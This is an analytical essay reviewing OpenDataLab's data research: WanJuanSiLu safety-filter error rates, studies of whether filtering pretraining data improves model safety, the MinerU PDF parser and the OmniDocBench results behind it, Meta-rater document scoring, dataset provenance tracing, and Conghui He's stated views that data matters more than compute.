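The team published error rates for WanJuanSiLu, a corpus from January 2025 named after the Silk Road. It has 312.7 billion tokens in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. The team calls these low-resource languages, though the label fits Russian poorly. *WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier trained to detect pornography, gambling, drugs and violence in all five languages. It caught 72% of the harmful documents in the team's test, and 58.9% of the documents it flagged were harmful.

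Those figures imply that about 11% of the test documents were harmful, but the team's inspectors found safety problems in only about 4.5% of a sample from the corpus. At that lower rate, 1,000 documents would include 45 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch 32 of them. It would also wrongly flag 58 of the 955 harmless ones (6.1%), so nearly two thirds of the documents it flagged would be harmless. Deleting them all would usefully cut the harmful share from 4.5% to about 1.4%, but Yu and colleagues' description of a "low misjudgment rate" is too generous. The lists of blocked sites and words would change these numbers somewhat.

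Even an accurate filter is only worthwhile if removing harmful text makes the model safer, and the evidence for that varies with the kind of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. But they could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering out medical knowledge worked better in larger models, and that removing individual tokens harmed the model's other abilities less than removing whole documents, which is what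 the WanJuan filters do.

Removing all toxic text, however, may make a model's toxicity harder to suppress. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text with varying amounts of added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. A model trained with 10% toxic data initially scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. After the researchers applied a mild correction to the models' internal activity during text generation, the first model scored 16.3 and the clean model 36.3. They explain that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), found that toxicity filtering reduced both toxic output and the ability to recognise toxicity.

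O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which appears in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, the WanJuan classifiers target content whose removal improves safety the least, at least in models that get safety training afterwards. The idea is still speculative, and the toxicity experiments used very small models. Developers still filter out such content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes removing sexual material and personal information before training, then adding separate safety training.

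## MinerU, research on data selection, and stated views on data

The WanJuan corpora consist mainly of web text, but much specialist knowledge is in journal articles, textbooks and company reports, which publishers usually distribute as PDFs. A PDF records where each character goes on the page, but often not which characters form a paragraph, a heading or a table. A scan is only a picture, so it doesn't even record the characters. A program that copies text straight across a two-column page will join each line of the left column to a line of the right, and a language model trained on the result will learn from garbled text.

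In 2024, the OpenDataLab team released MinerU, a free document-parsing tool that turns PDFs and scans into structured text for training or search. By March 2026, MinerU had over 300,000 users, 50,000 stars on GitHub and 1 billion "online services", according to OpenDataLab. On the homepage, as of April 2026, Conghui He describes the billion as API calls (requests from other programs) and says more than 100 companies use MinerU, including Google, Huawei and Alibaba. Anyone can check the stars, which work much like bookmarks, but the other figures come only from the team. One long document might also account for many calls.

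### How MinerU reads a page

The original MinerU uses several specialised models. One detects the layout, drawing a box around each block on the page and labelling it as text, a formula, a table and so on. Others convert the contents of the boxes, turning text into characters, formulas into LaTeX (a typesetting notation) and tables into HTML (the code of web pages). The program then puts the blocks in reading order and writes them to a file.

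Developers can improve each model separately, but errors carry over from one to the next. If the layout model mistakes a table for a paragraph, the text model will run the table's cells together into a sentence. A single vision-language model can instead read the whole page at once, but it sometimes invents text on crowded pages and needs a lot of computing power. Such models cut an image into patches and compare every patch with every other, so twice as many patches take four times as much work. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, and many of them are blank.

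*MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs a single model with 1.2 billion parameters in two steps. The program first shrinks the page to 1,036 by 1,036 pixels, which is enough for the model to find the blocks but not to read small print. This is about an eighth of the pixels in the A4 scan, so the model makes about 1/66 as many comparisons between patches. The program then cuts the blocks out of the original image, at up to 1.6 million pixels each, and the same model reads them separately. The model no longer compares patches in different blocks, so a page with ten equal blocks needs only a tenth of the comparisons. Niu and colleagues estimate that the method reduces computation roughly tenfold overall.

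### Better data for the same model

In April 2026 the team released MinerU2.5-Pro, which has the same architecture as MinerU2.5 and differs only in its training data and training procedure (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *MinerU2.5-Pro*). The team had noticed that parsers with very different designs failed on the same difficult pages, and concluded that the parsers' training data had the same gaps. The He cited here is Tianyao He, the second author; Conghui He and Dahua Lin are the corresponding authors.

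The obvious remedy is to train on more difficult pages, but existing models can't label those reliably. The team therefore ran three parsers (MinerU2.5, PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3-VL-30B) on each candidate example and compared their answers:

- **Easy:** MinerU2.5 agreed with at least one of the others, and the team accepted the shared answer as the label.
- **Medium:** the other two agreed with each other but not with MinerU2.5. The team considered these the most valuable examples, because MinerU2.5 got them wrong and other models showed that they were learnable.
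- **Hard:** all three disagreed, so there was no reliable label.

For the hard examples, the team tried to correct the labels with a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. Models are bad at spotting mistakes in their own LaTeX or HTML, so the team turned the code back into an image and had the model compare it with the original. A missing column is easier to see in a picture of a table than in its code. Where this failed, human experts labelled the examples, starting from drafts by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They labelled 192,000 in total. The automatically labelled set grew to 65.5 million examples, from under 10 million for MinerU2.5.

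The team's own observation implies a weakness in this method. If different parsers make the same mistakes on the same pages, they will sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and the method will treat the page as an easy example with a reliable label.

The team measured the improvement on OmniDocBench, a benchmark whose overall score averages three measures. For text, the benchmark counts the single-character changes needed to correct the output, relative to its length. For formulas, it compares the characters in images of the two versions, and for tables it compares the structure and the contents of the cells. MinerU2.5-Pro had an error rate of 0.036 on text and scored 97.29 on formulas and 93.42 on tables:

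(96.4 + 97.29 + 93.42) / 3 ≈ 95.7

The published score is 95.69, compared with 92.98 for MinerU2.5. The 2.71-point gain closes 39% of the gap to a perfect score. About two thirds of the gain comes from tables, where the score rose by 5.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also measured the score after each stage of training. The large new dataset added 1.31 points, and further training on hard examples added 0.96. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and is trained to favour the better ones, added 0.45. The team scored those answers with the same measures that OmniDocBench uses. These measures track accuracy, but a model trained on them can also learn formatting that scores well on the benchmark. The team also set the mix of tasks in the large dataset partly according to each task's weight in the benchmark's overall score.

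### The team's own benchmark

The OpenDataLab team builds both MinerU and the OmniDocBench benchmark, and it developed the measure for formulas. The benchmark covers nine kinds of documents, from academic papers to newspapers and handwritten notes. According to *OmniDocBench* (2024), models drafted the reference answers, annotators revised them and experts checked the result.

The team introduced version 1.6 in the same paper as MinerU2.5-Pro and made two main changes. One fixed a scoring flaw. If the answer key listed a multi-line formula as one block, a parser that produced the same formula in separate blocks could score almost zero. The new version tries different ways of splitting and joining the output and keeps the best match. The correction was reasonable and helped competitors, especially Gemini 3 Pro.

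The other change was to add 296 hard pages to the existing 1,355. This affects who comes first.

| Parser | Original pages | Hard pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 93.23 | 91.65 | 92.98 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 96.12 | 94.08 | 95.69 |
| GLM-OCR | 96.19 | 92.01 | 95.15 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 95.72 | 92.01 | 94.87 |

GLM-OCR is narrowly ahead on the original pages, so MinerU2.5-Pro's overall lead comes from the hard ones. The team chose these from pages on which its three parsers had disagreed. It had trained MinerU2.5-Pro on other examples of the same kind but kept the test pages out of training. The result is good evidence that the new data helped with such pages, but weaker evidence that MinerU2.5-Pro is the best parser for difficult documents in general, since another team might have picked different hard pages.

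The improvement over MinerU2.5 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the hard pages. It is slightly larger on the original pages (2.89 points) than on all of them (2.71). MinerU2.5-Pro also scored higher than general models from around the start of 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro (92.85) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (86.52). A 241-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, from Conghui He's own laboratory, had the lowest score in the comparison (83.61).

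Developers of other parsers also use OmniDocBench. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) uses version 1.6 to test parsing of whole documents, along with other benchmarks such as olmOCR-Bench. On the homepage, Conghui He claims that Google Gemini and OpenAI GPT have "officially adopted" OmniDocBench, and that it is the only benchmark by a Chinese team in their core evaluations. The homepage doesn't name a model or report in which either company did so. OmniDocBench is public, so a company can report a score on it without endorsing it or consulting the team.

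### Meta-rater

Parsing provides more text, but developers still have to choose what to train on. Many quality filters rank documents by a single score, such as educational value. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines 25 scores. According to the paper, 11 are simple statistics, such as the number of sentences, and three measure how closely a document's wording resembles that of books, Wikipedia or mathematical text.

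The other 11 scores come from classifiers. Two come from the WanJuan-CC classifiers for advertising and fluency, and four come from new classifiers for professionalism (how much expert knowledge a text contains), readability, reasoning and cleanliness. To build the new classifiers, the team had a 70-billion-parameter language model rate 500,000 documents and trained small models to imitate its ratings.

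Each document's overall score is a weighted sum,

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₂₅q₂₅,

where each q is a quality score and each w is its weight. The difficulty is choosing the weights, because testing every combination on a full-sized model would be far too expensive. The team instead used trial models with only 18 million parameters. It picked a random set of weights, selected the documents that scored highest, trained a trial model on them and measured how well the model predicted unseen text. It repeated this with other random weights and found that 256 trial models were enough. Then it fitted a statistical model to the results, predicted the outcome for many more sets of weights, and averaged the most promising ones.

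The size of the trial models made little difference. When the team repeated the process with 46-million-parameter models, 94.6% of the selected documents were the same. Educational value received the largest weight, at 5.64%, and writing style received almost none, at 0.05%. Equal weights would be 4% each, so no single score dominates.

The team then trained full models from scratch on documents chosen either with Meta-rater or at random, and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

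| Model size | Training tokens | Random | Meta-rater | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 43.78% | 47.01% | 3.23 |
| 3.3 billion | 100 billion | 52.98% | 54.71% | 1.73 |
| 7.2 billion | 150 billion | 52.12% | 55.24% | 3.12 |

In the smallest model, general knowledge improved most, by 6.11 points. Averaging the 25 scores equally gave 44.65%, so the learned weights helped. But choosing documents by educational value alone, the best single score, gave 46.16%, only 0.85 points below the full method.

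Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the benefit holds for larger models. But with random data, the 7.2-billion-parameter model did worse than the one less than half its size, despite training on 50% more tokens. Something may have gone wrong in the larger training runs, so I would not give much weight to the 3.12-point gain.

With Meta-rater's selection, the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed only half as many tokens to match the result from random data. But scoring the documents took about 1.4 times as much computation as training the model, so for one model of that size, scoring uses more computation than it saves. Scoring makes more sense for larger models, since it came to only 17% of the computation for the 3.3-billion-parameter one. Other developers can also reuse the scores, which the team published for a corpus of 627 billion tokens.

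*Meta-rater* won the Best Theme Paper Award at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for language research. Conghui He was the corresponding author, and Ren Ma led the project. Conghui He describes the award as "Top 3 from 8,000+ submissions", but it is given for a paper on the conference's special theme and doesn't rank that paper against all submissions.

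### Tracing where datasets come from

Conghui He also co-authored work led by Lijun Wu on post-training datasets. Developers often build these from older datasets, and the documentation may not make clear what went into them. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes an automated way to trace a dataset's sources. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 83 popular text datasets.

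Their system uses language models to read a dataset's description, papers and code pages, and to list the datasets that its creators drew on. It repeats this for each of those datasets, and people review the uncertain cases. Starting from the 83 datasets, it traced a network of 430, with 971 links between them. The system depends on documentation, so it can miss undocumented sources.

The network helped the team find duplicates. In the open-instruct-v1 dataset, 46.48% of the examples were redundant because its creators had included both a collection and a larger one that contained it. The team also found test questions in 19 datasets. Caco-1.3M, apparently one of Wu's own, had inherited 37.95% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math, although its creators never added the benchmark directly. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore do well on Omni-Math partly by remembering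 the answers. Wu and Wentao Zhang are also working with Conghui He on a tutorial on data at ACL 2026.

### Conghui He's stated views

Conghui He argues on the homepage that data, no longer algorithms or compute, is the main bottleneck in AI. In this view, most accumulated human knowledge is in PDFs, scans and handwritten notes that models can't read. Conghui He gives no estimate of the share, and leads the team that makes a tool to address the problem. The Meta-rater experiments offer some support for looking beyond the web. When the team selected documents only from Common Crawl, its model did worse in all three areas than when it also used other sources.

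Conghui He writes that the team made MinerU open source "not out of idealism, but out of strategy". He argues that data infrastructure, like roads, becomes more valuable as more people use it, and that 300,000 developers proved the decision right. That number shows that MinerU is popular, but not what the laboratory gained or how a paid version would have done.

Conghui He also claims that improving data gives a better return than adding compute, at least until someone finds a fundamentally better model architecture. On the homepage, Conghui He supports this by comparing two models from early 2025. Grok 3 used 200,000 graphics chips and "gained 10%" on an unspecified measure, while DeepSeek-R1 achieved similar results much more cheaply through reinforcement learning and data distillation.

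This is a poor test of the claim because reinforcement learning is a training method, not an improvement in data. Distillation, which trains one model on the output of another, is more relevant. Zhuang and colleagues cite research by DeepSeek in which small models trained on examples of careful reasoning matched models ten times their size. But when a larger model produces those examples, someone has to pay for that model first.

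MinerU2.5-Pro is better evidence, since the team improved the model without changing its architecture. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of additional compute. MinerU2.5-Pro processed about 69 million examples in its two main training stages, compared with about 16 million for MinerU2.5, and the team used still more compute to label them. Training MinerU2.5 on its old data for the same length of time would be a fairer comparison.

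For large general models, the evidence is mixed. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Better data may be part of that progress, but Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is hard to reconcile with Conghui He's statement that the industry has solved the problem of scaling compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filters stop helping when compute is plentiful, which also counts against his view. His view seems most plausible for small, specialised models like MinerU, where good examples are scarce and a larger model would cost more to run on every page.

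OpenDataLab's team page also lists Chinese press reports about Conghui He's work, including a conversation about DeepSeek and the importance of data. Neither that page nor the homepage contains a statement by Conghui He on AI safety, risk or governance.
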